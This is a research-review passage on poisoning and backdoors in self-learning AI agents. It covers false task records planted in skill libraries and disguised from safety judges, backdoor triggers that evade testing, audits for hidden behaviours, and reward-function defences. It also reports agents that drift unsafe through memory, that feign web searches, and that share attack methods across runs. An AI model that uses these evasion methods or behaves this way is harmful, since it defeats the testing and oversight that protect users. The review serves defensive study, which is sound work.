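SkillClaw (2026) pools work sessions from many users. A language model compares the sessions with the current skill library and decides whether to refine a skill, create one or do nothing. SkillClaw shares accepted skills with all users, so one user's sessions can change another user's agent. Trace2Skill (2026) collects complete task records. Separate language models search the successes for useful methods and the failures for missing advice, and later steps merge their findings into a skill.

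Both systems look for recurring patterns, since a single odd event is probably an accident. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who exploits this by adding false records. In batches of 30 records, one false record put the target behaviour into the skill in 5 of 25 trials, two did so in 21, and three in all 25. With three false records in a batch of 100, the attack still worked in 22 of 25 trials. This resembles the finding by Souly and colleagues that poisoning a model in pretraining takes a near-constant number of documents, although the batches here were tiny.

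The false records worked best when the target behaviour seemed to explain why the task had succeeded. Records that mentioned the behaviour in only one place worked in 8 of 25 trials. A system that learns from experience has to decide which actions deserve credit for a result, and the attacker influences that decision.

### How abstraction hides an attack

A skill made from a task record leaves out most of the record, including details that might reveal an attack. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) wrote 65 task records in which a harmful action had an ordinary-sounding purpose. A language model used as a safety judge flagged 98.5% of these records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the 264 skills that a system called SkillX made from them.

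Part of the drop came from the harmless names and descriptions that SkillX gave the skills. In a sample of 30, the judge flagged 36.7% when it saw only the code and 10.0% when it also saw the name and description. But the drop probably exaggerates how much SkillX hid, because each record produced about four skills and some of these may have contained no harmful step. On a second system, Anything2Skill, detection fell less, from 100% to 44.4%. It also rejected more than half of the disguised records and all 65 records in a matching set with openly malicious wording.

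SkillX stores skills separately from the original records, so deleting the records doesn't remove the skills. The agent selected a harmful skill in 10 of 25 test tasks before Ying and colleagues deleted the records and in 8 afterwards. An operator who finds a malicious record therefore has to find every skill that came from it, which requires a log of each skill's sources.

### What access the attacker needs

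Adding complete task records requires access that many attackers lack. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, studied an attacker who can only add practice tasks with reference answers. The agent creates the misleading experience itself by carrying out these tasks. In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, by Luo, Wang and Shu (2026), the attacker has even less access and submits tasks as an ordinary user would.

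In *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the attacker selects genuine successes for the agent to learn from and attaches explanations of why each one succeeded, without changing what the agent did.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | Amount | Success rate | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Complete task records | 3 of 30 | 91.0% in SkillClaw, 61.5% in Trace2Skill | The behaviour appears in the skill file |
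| Ying and colleagues | Complete task records | 65 disguised records | 56.2% in SkillX, 89.2% in Anything2Skill | The system selects a skill that the detectors judge harmful |
| Lin and colleagues | Tasks and reference answers | 20 added to 40 or 50 | 79.6% on average | The agent performs the chosen action when the trigger is present |
| Luo and colleagues | Tasks only | 20 of 40 | 46% and 51% with the default model, up to 71% with others | The agent performs the action and also completes the user's task |
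| Zhang and colleagues | A selection of genuine successes, with explanations | 15 | 18% to 96% | The agent makes the kind of error the attacker wanted |

Blocking direct edits to the skill files seems to offer little protection. With the default model, Luo and colleagues achieved a 51.7% success rate by writing the rule directly into the skill, and the task-only attack came within about six percentage points of that. Their attacker normally supplied half of the batch, but supplying only 5 of the 40 tasks still gave a success rate of 39.4%.

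The attacks' success rates vary widely. When Zhang and colleagues tried the attacks by Chen's and Ying's teams on two systems, the complete target behaviour reached the skill in only 3 of 36 attempts. Chen's attack failed all nine times on Trace2Skill, where Chen and colleagues had reported a 61.5% success rate. The target behaviour may explain much of the difference, since success in Chen and colleagues' own tests on Trace2Skill ranged from 18.7% for disabling security checks to 82.7% for deleting source files.

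### A corrupted skill file may do nothing

A planted instruction has to pass through several more steps before it affects a task. Lin and colleagues describe four stages: the system writes the rule into a skill, the agent loads that skill, the agent follows the rule, and the intended effect occurs. In one experiment with a simpler attack, the share of runs in which the system wrote the rule into a skill rose from 40% to 80%, but the agent stopped loading the skill, so the attack had no effect.

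Chen and colleagues measured only the first stage. Their 91.0% result is strong evidence that false experience can corrupt a skill file, but they didn't measure how often an agent would act on the corrupted file. Ying and colleagues also checked which skills the system selected, but 305 of the 356 skills in their SkillX library came from poisoned or openly malicious records. Because the system had so few other skills to choose from, we can't infer much about a normal library from the 56.2% success rate. The system also selected a harmful skill for 3 of 15 ordinary tasks.

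Lin's and Luo's teams provide better evidence of run-time effects because they tested the finished agents on new tasks. The attack by Lin's team lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks by an average of only 1.1 percentage points. In a harder version, the attacker tried to make the agent answer wrongly when the trigger was present. With one model, this worked on 80.0% of the questions the agent otherwise answered correctly, and with another it worked on 54.1%.

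Much of this success depended on preparation. The attacker rehearsed on a copy of the learning system, checked which of the four stages each attempt failed at, and revised the tasks. When the attacker had the overall success rate but not the results for each stage, its attacks succeeded only 27.8% of the time on average. Many of the planted actions in both studies were harmless markers, such as an extra line in an answer. An agent might refuse to carry out an openly dangerous action it had learned the same way.

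### Successes that teach the wrong lesson

An accounts agent might delete repeated rows from an invoice file because someone imported the file twice. The deletion is correct and passes the check on the agent's work. But if the agent learns from many such cases that repeated rows are errors, it will later delete genuine orders from a customer who buys the same thing every week.

Zhang and colleagues' attack relies on this kind of overgeneralisation. Every record describes a real success, so verifying the results doesn't reveal the problem. In one test, the agent judged whether one sentence followed from another. Its accuracy was 94% after learning from ordinary successes and 24% after learning from the attacker's selection. Across six combinations of task and learning system, the attack's success rate ranged from 17.86% to 95.71%.

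The correct records weren't enough by themselves. Removing the attached explanations in the sentence test brought accuracy back to 96%. A developer could discard outside explanations and keep only the record of what happened. This might help much less on other tasks, since it raised accuracy only from 44.05% to 45.24% in a programming test. Honest agents also explain their own successes and can make the same mistake without an attacker.

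### Defences against poisoned experience

Because these systems look for repeated patterns, a defence can check who repeated them. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that accepts a pattern only if at least three users and three distinct groups of records support it, with none of them dominating. The rule blocked all 25 attacks that came from a single group and accepted the only honest example in the test. One honest example is too few to estimate how many useful lessons the rule would reject, and an attacker with several convincing accounts might satisfy it.

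Other defences inspect the skill or the agent's actions. On 15 attack tasks in SkillX, Ying and colleagues found that a safety review of new skills left one harmful selection, a monitor that blocked risky actions left none, and using both left two. The review had removed some skills, so the system chose others whose actions the monitor didn't recognise. These numbers are very small, but they show why adding a second defence doesn't always help. On Anything2Skill, attacks still succeeded 85% of the time with the same monitor, and 20% of the time after the researchers added patterns from the attacks it had missed.

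Luo and colleagues also tested versions of two language models with extra safety training. Attack success fell from 53.9% to 43.3% with the smaller model but rose from 47.8% to 51.7% with the larger one. Further clean updates didn't remove the planted rule either. After up to five rounds, the attack still worked 42% to 47% of the time.

Like a false memory, a poisoned skill can create records that seem to confirm it. Chen and colleagues warn of this effect but stopped after one cycle and didn't measure it. Checking whether an agent still succeeds with the skill removed could show whether the behaviour was necessary.

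### Graders and training environments

Some companies train models for customers, who supply the tasks and the reward function. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) found that a hostile training environment can cheaply undo a model's safety training.

Their proposed defence probes the reward function during training. The model normally writes 24 answers to each task. The company replaces six of these with harmful answers from a separate model, then sends all 24 to the customer's reward function without revealing which are which. It calculates

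δ = mean reward of the planted answers − mean reward of the model's own answers

If the planted answers average 7 and the others average 2, the difference, δ, is 5, so the reward function seems to favour harm. Whenever δ is zero or more, the company reverses the sign of the rewards for that group, and training pushes the model away from the answers the customer preferred. If δ is negative, training goes ahead as usual. The model never trains on the planted answers.

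Across three agent tasks, the defence reduced the average harmfulness score after an attack from 49.7 to 14.5, and average task accuracy barely changed (68.6% with the defence, 68.0% without). An attacker who knows about the probe can give low rewards to answers that look planted. Huang and colleagues report that this did not defeat the defence, because it also lowered the rewards for some of the model's own harmful answers, which disrupted the attacker's training.

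The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results. The chance of missing a harmful reward function in one group is at most 2 × exp(−*m* × *g*²/2), where *m* is the number of planted answers or of the model's own answers, whichever is smaller, and *g* is the expected gap between their rewards, as a share of the maximum reward. With six planted answers, this bound is about 10% even if *g* is 1, its maximum.

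The probe also detects only the kinds of harm that the company thinks to plant, so a reward function that subtly favours one supplier's products would probably pass. And the defence requires a trusted party between the grader and the learning rule, and a self-rewarding model has no such party.

Biased graders can do damage without hostile intent. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on conversations that simulated users had rated highly. Models trained on biased users' favourites became more dishonest than those trained on normal users' favourites. The difference was smaller with KTO, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, than when the models imitated the chosen conversations.

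### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can inherit a trait from its predecessor through data that has no visible connection to it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), a model that preferred owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models didn't start from the same base model.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's preference for owls depends on the sum of two weights, *a* + *b*, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *c*. Training the first model to prefer owls raises *a* by 1, which also changes its numbers. The second model starts with the original weights and learns to match the new numbers, so *a* + *c* must rise by 1. Ordinary training splits this increase equally, raising *a* and *c* by 0.5 each. The second model's preference for owls therefore rises by 0.5, although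 it was trained only on numbers. If the preference and the numbers depended on separate weights, training on the numbers would not change the preference.

Clarke and colleagues extended this finding in experiments on number lists and German answers, where the hidden trait could depend on a trigger and clean data could make it stronger. A person or filter reading the lists would find nothing suspicious to remove.

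Developers can reduce the risk by training the new model from a different base, but a self-improving system usually builds its next version from the current one or a closely related model. Similar faults in two related models don't prove that one passed the fault to the other. Gong and colleagues note that both faults may have the same outside cause, so researchers need to know where each model's training data came from.

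### One bad answer in an amplification tree

In iterated distillation and amplification, wrong answers can spread even when they are rare. Suppose every answer combines five simpler ones and is wrong if any of them is wrong. If the first model makes independent mistakes on 0.1% of questions, the combined answers are wrong about 0.5% of the time. A second model that imitates these answers perfectly has the same error rate, and its copies then help answer harder questions.

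| Rounds of amplification | Original answers behind each result | Chance that the result is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 25 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 125 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 625 | 46.5% |

Designers can slow this growth by asking three copies each question and taking the majority answer. If the copies' errors were independent, two or more would be wrong only about three times in a million, and the chance of a wrong result after four rounds would fall to about 0.2%. But the copies have the same weights, so a backdoor or misleading web page that causes one to answer wrongly is likely to affect all three.

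An attacker can therefore change the final result by corrupting the answer to one small question in the tree. Distillation then trains a new model to give that result, and copies of the new model may repeat it in other trees. The person at the top could catch the error by checking each step, but the method is meant to answer questions too large for that person to check alone.

Training on wrong answers can also change behaviour on other subjects. Liu and colleagues mixed incorrect medical answers into otherwise clean training data. Even when the incorrect answers made up 1% of the examples, dishonesty on unrelated tests rose by about 30 percentage points for one model and 24 for another. Liu and colleagues didn't test amplification, but their results suggest that a faithful copy of a mostly correct predecessor could still inherit a serious fault.

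### Misevolution without an attacker

Shao and colleagues use the term misevolution for self-improvement that goes wrong in ways nobody intended. They tested each of the four parts separately.

| Part that changes | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained on tasks they had created themselves | Safety scores fell for every model tested |
| Memory | A coding agent drew lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
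| Tools | Agents built a tool for a harmless task, then faced a similar task with a possible security risk | On average, 65.5% of cases were unsafe |
| Workflow | A system revised its steps 20 times to improve at coding | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The models gradually became less safe as they trained on tasks they had created themselves, even though none of the tasks were openly harmful. Some of the models started as base models with little safety training, but a computer-use agent also stopped refusing harmful instructions and lost its earlier caution about phishing websites.

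The revised workflow, which also looked harmless, produced three solutions independently and chose the best one. For harmful requests, the selection step tended to pick more detailed solutions, which could also be more dangerous. A grader designed to reward thoroughness thus made the system less safe without any tampering.

Memory could suddenly make an agent unsafe. Shao and colleagues ran a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds and tested it after every ten. It behaved safely until round 60, when it abruptly stopped doing so. In the preceding rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it learned to associate refunds with good ratings. A customer trying to exploit the agent could teach it the same association without knowing anything about how it learns.

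Some of the paper's evidence comes from constructed tests rather than spontaneous failures. In a larger memory test, the researchers wrote the past experiences. In more than 60% of cases, leading models then chose actions that had worked before but harmed users or the business, compared with none when they had no memory. A tool test used 371 samples of planted malicious code, and the best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. This result is evidence about attacks, although the paper reports it under misevolution.

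Simple instructions and extra safety training helped, but not enough. Telling agents to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%. Asking them to check outside code for danger raised one model's refusal rate from 7.28% to 69.0%. Extra safety training after self-improvement raised one model's safety score only from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was below its original level.

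Liu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool experiments with newer models. They again found that agents exploited misleading rewards and reused unsafe tools, and concluded that safety reminders gave only superficial protection. Several of the researchers had also worked on the first study, so the replication isn't independent. Liu and colleagues also studied agents that changed their own settings after reading posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that learning from this open environment may not make agents less safe.

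### How much of the harm needs malice

Many of these agents became less safe while learning from honest tasks, but often the weakness caused harm only if someone exploited it. A coding agent that refuses fewer harmful requests does damage when a person makes such a request, and an insecure tool may cause no trouble until it receives a malicious file.

Other failures can happen without a malicious person. In one of the hand-written memory cases, a medical agent had learned that reassurance pleased patients, so it suggested deep breathing to someone who had been shot. The user and the feedback in the agent's memory were both honest, but the agent applied what had earned good ratings to a completely different situation.

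Deliberate attacks can change an agent's behavior more precisely than ordinary drift. A planted skill could make an agent redirect one company's payments whenever a certain phrase appears, which drift is unlikely to do. An attacker can also keep the agent's normal performance high, whereas accidental changes may affect many tasks and leave more evidence.

These differences affect which defences work. Chen and colleagues' rule about independent sources could stop one person from planting a false lesson, but it would not block the lesson that refunds earn good ratings, because many unrelated customers would support it.

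## Checking each update assumes that harm shows in tests

A developer who can't keep false data out of an agent's ratings, memories and skills can still let it learn, then test each new version and undo bad changes. It doesn't matter who supplied the data, as long as harmful changes show up in the tests.

*Physical AI* (2026), a paper on robots, describes the usual procedure. Developers look for something the agent does badly, collect experience of it and update a copy of the agent offline. They test the copy on old tasks, new tasks and safety limits, and release it only if it meets thresholds they set in advance. They also track versions so they can go back to an earlier one.

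*Learning on the Job* (2026) lists the need to repeat safety testing as one of the main drawbacks of updating an agent's weights, and instead studies agents with fixed weights and an external memory. But a new memory can also change what an agent does, so this design avoids repeated testing only if nobody tests the memory.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

Suppose an agent responds harmfully to a share *p* of the prompts that users send, and testers draw *n* of these prompts at random. The chance that no test produces a harmful response is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* tests without a harmful response, testers can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is below about 3/*n*. The approximation is rough when *n* is small. For ten such tests it gives 30%, while *Scan the Skill, Govern the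 Action* (2026) gives the exact limit as 25.9%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to eight public test suites. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that passes all of them might still fail on 1 prompt in 700. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful behaviour that appears on 1 in 100,000 prompts, testers need 299,572 prompts. At that rate, a service that answers 10 million prompts a day would give 100 harmful answers daily.

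An agent that gets a new version every five hours, like Cursor's, has 4.8 versions a day, so testing each one to this standard takes about 1.4 million tests a day. A large company might pay for that if each test is a short question, but a single test of a coding agent can involve hours of work. Fewer tests per version are needed if a fault persists across versions, because the tests of successive versions then add up. With 60,000 fresh prompts per version, testers would have a 95% chance of seeing the fault within five versions, or about a day, but users would be exposed to it in the meantime.

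The formula assumes that the tests are independent. Kaur points out that many test prompts come from a small number of templates. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 300,000 of them provide only as much information as about 158,000 independent ones.

The prompts must also resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts. Its estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. For example, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator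 while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the real figure was 35.2. They also warn that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

Testers may also want to know how likely they are to see a new kind of failure. A classic estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of tests. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 10,000 tests, the chance that the next test reveals a new kind is about 0.12%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on this chance that testers can check after every test, so they can stop once it is low enough. The guarantee requires a fixed pattern of use, and if the test tasks follow a different pattern, testers must know how the two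 differ. It also applies to only one system, so testers of a learning agent can't simply carry the count over to the next version.

### An attacker who chooses the trigger

These calculations are too optimistic if someone has planted a backdoor, because the attacker decides which prompts cause harm. Suppose the trigger is a combination of three ordinary words, each of which appears independently in 1 of 1,000 prompts. The combination appears in one prompt in a billion, so testers would need about three billion random prompts to be likely to see it, but the attacker can use it in every prompt they send. As Kaur notes, a clean result is no evidence of how the system will behave in deployment unless something links the test prompts to the prompts the system will receive.

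Real triggers are often less precise than this. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), ordinary prompts set off one-word triggers about 1% of the time and five-word triggers about 0.1%. At 0.1%, 3,000 random prompts would probably expose the trigger, if the testers recognised the harm. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could produce harmful responses. But an attacker who controls enough of the training data can include prompts that nearly match the trigger, paired with normal answers, which should make the trigger more exact.

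Things other than a phrase can trigger a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the pieces of the trigger are spread across a conversation, and others in which further fine-tuning activates the backdoor. A continually learning agent might activate such a backdoor itself at its next update, after the current version has passed every test.

The data used to plant a backdoor usually contains the trigger, so developers could look for backdoors by replaying the interactions that the agent has just learned from. If an attacker supplied 250 of a million interactions, about 12,000 random replays would have a 95% chance of including one of them. But replaying an interaction reveals the harm only if the harm appears on that same prompt. The poisoned requests behind Clarke and colleagues' German backdoor were only for lists of numbers, so replaying them would probably have revealed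 nothing.

### How often audits find planted behaviour

Several research teams have measured how well auditors can find behaviours deliberately hidden in a model. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent audited 56 models by questioning them, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with hidden behaviours to five clean controls. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports results for a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct triggers.

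| Method | What the auditor knows in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, ordinary chat | That the model has a planted behaviour | Found in 35.5% of audits |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, chat with the best extra tool | The same | Found in 58.0% of audits |
| Microsoft's scanner | Neither the trigger nor the behaviour | Detected 36 of 41 poisoned models, with no false alarms on 13 clean ones |
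| Kane and colleagues, ten prompting attacks | The suspected behaviour | Could not tell the models from their controls |
| Kane and colleagues, limited fine-tuning | Examples of the suspected behaviour | Separated all five models from their controls |

The AuditBench figures are generous, since an audit succeeded if any of the agent's ten guesses was right. But they may understate what auditing can achieve, because the auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that others have since overtaken. The best tool had a second model write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Its success rates were above 80% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but it gave almost no benefit on models that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

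The scanner's results are for backdoors with a fixed output, and the scanner was less consistent when the planted behaviour was writing insecure code. Thirteen clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of 20%. At that rate, the scanner would raise about one false alarm a day for an agent with a new version every five hours.

Kane and colleagues' method trains a small part of the model, often 3% to 10% of its parameters, on examples that openly show the suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour in some hidden context learns faster than a clean model to show it everywhere. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and a developer checking an update could use the previous version as the control. But each suspected behaviour needs its own training run, and the method can't find a behaviour that nobody suspects. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other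 methods in a realistic audit.

Targeted tests can be extremely efficient. Kaur gives a hypothetical example in which one well-aimed attempt provides as much evidence as 4,400 ordinary prompts. Their main limitation is that the developer has to know what to look for. If the developer tests for favouritism towards one hotel and the attacker has promoted another, the tests will miss it.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried to avoid this need for a suspect. They trained a clean public model to copy the suspicious model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two models still differed. For a backdoor that responded to expressions of love for Harry Potter, the method scored 0.78 out of 1 at ranking related prompts above others, compared with 0.18 for a random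 order. However, their test set included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, and a trigger with no ordinary prompts near it would be harder to find. The method scored only 0.40 on a backdoor whose trigger was a fixed string.

### How release testing loses the last word

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that safety work before release no longer settles how an agent behaves if the agent keeps learning afterward. Continual learning lets users slip suspicious data past filters one item at a time, and it also makes the agents people use hard to reproduce in a test.

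After six months at work, an agent has a memory of things it kept because they seemed useful. Those memories led it to do other things, which it also remembered. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that testers might build an artificial memory of the same size but couldn't simulate this selection process. They could instead copy a real agent, including its memory, and test the copy. That would be more realistic, but it would expose a user's private records to the testers, who would have to repeat the test as the memory grew.

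Each user's agent also develops differently. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) says that developers should ideally test an agent after every step of learning, but that this is infeasible when steps are frequent and specific to each user. In a hypothetical scenario from Chan, every Fortune 500 company has its own model that updates every minute. That makes 720,000 versions a day, and running 300,000 tests on each would take 216 billion tests a day. Testing a sample of agents takes less work but leaves many unchecked. If a service has a million personal agents and 300 chosen at random are all clean, up to 1% of the rest, or about 10,000 agents, could still be poisoned.

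Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how agents change instead of testing single versions. Developers would run agents through long simulated histories, some of them hostile, before release, and train monitors to forecast how a real agent will change. This could reveal common ways that agents come to behave badly, though an attacker may find one that the simulations didn't include.

One counter-argument to the worry about memory, from the Alignment Forum discussion of *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, is that selection among text memories is milder than selection during training. On this view, if training didn't give an agent harmful goals, ordinary use probably won't either. This is plausible for goals that arise by themselves, but an attacker can keep supplying harmful entries until one survives.

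### Small, readable and repeated updates

One reply is to limit how far an agent can move from the version its developers tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a measurable limit on drift, with automatic re-evaluation when an agent exceeds it. This suits gradual changes, such as an assistant that slowly stops refusing dangerous requests. It does little against a backdoor if drift is measured as an average. If the limit allows 0.1% of responses to change, a backdoor that changes the responses to 1 in 100,000 prompts uses only a hundredth of that limit.

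Readable updates allow more precise tests. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) describes a way to test one entry in an agent's text memory. The researchers freeze the memory, run the agent on later tasks with and without the entry, and repeat each comparison five times. Testing all 500 entries of a memory on ten tasks would take about 25,000 runs. The method should catch entries that do harm only in combination, since removing any one of them breaks the combination. But the harm has to appear in at least one of the tasks, and if the agent has copied a false claim into a second entry, removing the first may change nothing.

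Daily training in the agent's intended character gives developers a regular chance to correct drift, but it's less promising against backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, ordinary safety training doesn't reliably remove backdoors, although a specialised method, targeted latent adversarial training, has weakened some without requiring developers to know the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training a model on its visible failures can teach it to hide its trigger better.

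### What going back can restore

If an update turns out to be harmful, the developer can restore an earlier version. This worked for OpenAI's sycophantic model because the problem appeared within days and OpenAI knew which release had caused it.

Restoring an agent to an earlier version doesn't return money it sent to the wrong account or remove anything it has passed to others. *Towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals* describes a 2026 incident in which AI agents used code repositories, credentials and public message boards to share ways of attacking computer systems across separate runs. If a developer restored one of those agents, it could read the same message board and learn the same attacks again, so the developer would also have to find and clean the shared material.

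The developer must also decide how far back to go. An agent that updates every five hours produces 144 versions in 30 days. A developer who knows the trigger and has kept every version can find the first bad one in at most eight tests, by testing the middle version and then repeating this on the half that contains the change. Without the trigger, the developer has to guess, and may discard legitimate learning or leave the backdoor in place.

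An agent may first misbehave several updates after it was poisoned, because later training on clean data can bring out a hidden backdoor, as it did in Clarke and colleagues' experiments. A developer who restores the last version that behaved well could therefore keep the backdoor, and further training on clean data might bring it out again.

With a log of the data behind each update, which the Oxford initiative also recommends, the developer can instead start from a version that predates the attack and repeat the later updates without the attacker's data. This preserves most of the legitimate learning, but the developer has to identify which data came from the attacker, and after a month they might have to rerun all 144 updates.

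## Learning methods that tolerate dishonest data, and their costs

A developer who can't tell which data came from an attacker can still choose a learning method that limits the damage. Such a method still relies on some assumption about the data, such as that most of the people providing it are honest, or that the total amount of false feedback stays below a known figure.

### The median and its breaking point

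Suppose 100 people rate an answer from 1 to 10. Eighty honest people give it 8, and 20 attackers give it 1. The mean falls to 6.6, but the median (the middle rating when sorted) is still 8. If 51 of the 100 raters were attackers, the median would be 1.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest share of false data that can move it as far as an attacker likes. On a scale with no upper or lower limit, a single false rating can do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point is practically zero. The median has bounded influence, meaning that one rating can move it only a limited amount, however extreme the rating is. Its breakdown point is one half, because the median stays within the range of the honest ratings as long as most ratings are honest. No method can do better from the ratings alone, because if 50 people rate an answer 8 and 50 rate it 1, either group could be lying.

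When fewer than half the ratings are false, how well the median resists them depends on how much honest people agree. Suppose the 80 honest ratings are spread evenly from 1 to 10, with eight people choosing each number. Their mean and median are both 5.5. Adding 20 false ratings of 1 lowers the mean to 4.6 and the median to 4, so the median can do worse than the mean on a divisive question.

An attacker can use fake accounts to increase the share of dishonest ratings. Against 80 honest raters, the attacker needs 81 accounts to control the median, but six are enough if only five people have rated a question. Decoupled feedback had the same weakness, since an attacker could defeat its majority by adding observation points. A breakdown point of one half therefore gives little protection unless accounts are hard to create.

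Rules that discard unusual ratings can also discard those of honest people. Suppose 90 sighted users give a new page design 8, and ten blind users whose screen readers can't open it give it 1. The median is 8. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest 10% of ratings before averaging, is also 8. The ordinary mean is 7.3, which is at least a slight sign of a problem. Ten fake accounts could have produced the same ratings, so no rule that uses only the numbers can keep the blind users' ratings and reject the fake ones. To find out whether the low ratings reflect a real fault, someone has to test the page with a screen reader.

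### Budgets for false feedback

An agent that learns by trial and error also chooses what to try next, so a few dishonest data points early on can have lasting effects. Theorists study this with bandit problems, named after slot machines, in which the learner picks an option each round and sees a reward for that option only.

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018) defined a corruption budget C for bandit problems, which limits the sum of the attacker's changes to the rewards over all rounds. Even a small budget can make standard methods discard the best option, as *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) points out. For example, an assistant might try two styles of answer 100 times each, then keep the more popular one forever. The better style earns 70 thumbs-up and the other 50. An attacker who cancels 21 of the 70 makes the assistant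 keep the worse style and lose about 200,000 thumbs-up over the next million answers.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, studied a learner whose options change from round to round. It describes each option by *d* features and predicts the reward as a weighted sum of them. The attacker sees which option the learner picked before changing the reward. If the learner knows C, its regret over *T* rounds is at most about

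*d*√*T* + *d*C

ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from noisy rewards, and the second is the cost of the attack. Both match the best that any method can guarantee.

The method gives less weight to feedback on unfamiliar options. Each observation gets a weight of min(1, *a*/*u*), where *u* measures the learner's uncertainty about the option and *a* is a threshold that the designers lower if they expect a larger attack. With *a* = 0.1, feedback on an option with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets full weight, while feedback on one with an uncertainty of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.2. Lies do the most damage where the learner has little other evidence, so the lower weights limit that damage, but they also reduce the influence of honest feedback about new options.

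*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) shows that without this weighting, a standard learner can have a regret of about C√*T*, up to a maximum of about *T*, so C multiplies √*T* instead of being added to it. With a million rounds and a budget of 1,000, C√*T* reaches that maximum, and the learner may do badly in almost every round. The weighted method's bound in the same case, with ten features, is about 20,000, or 0.02 per round.

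### Budgets for false comparisons

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) extended the approach to learning from comparisons. The learner shows a person two options and is told which one they prefer. An attacker who sees the pair and the true preference can reverse up to C answers. The regret is at most about (*d*√*T* + *d*C)/κ, and again no method can guarantee a better rate in general.

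The new quantity, κ, is the smallest slope of the curve that converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability of a vote for one of them. In the Bradley–Terry model, the slope is 0.25 when the answers are equally good, and it shrinks as one becomes clearly better. Raising the largest possible score difference from 2 to 6 raises 1/κ from about 10 to about 400, which makes the bound about 40 times as large.

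For the Bradley–Terry model, Di and colleagues found a second method that removes κ from the √*T* term. They couldn't remove it from the term with C, because an attacker who sees each pair can save the false answers for comparisons where the slope is lowest.

An agent that concentrates on avoiding bad outcomes may be easier to corrupt. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, the learner maximises its average result over the worst share α of outcomes. When it knows how its actions affect the world, its regret bound is about (*d*/κ)√(*T*/α) + *d*C/(κα), where C is the amount of corruption. Considering only the worst 5% of outcomes, rather than all of them, makes the first term about 4.5 times as large and the corruption term 20 times as large. A few false answers can distort a small part of the results more than they distort the whole. Because the bound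 is only an upper limit, it doesn't prove that corruption always harms cautious agents more.

### Guessing the attacker's budget

These methods need a value for C, the number of false answers to tolerate, before learning starts. If it is too low, Di and colleagues' bound grows in proportion to *T*, the number of rounds, which gives no protection. Setting it too high weakens the guarantee even when nobody attacks. For example, with ten features and a million rounds, preparing for 10,000 false answers raises the bound from about 10,000 to 110,000, ignoring κ.

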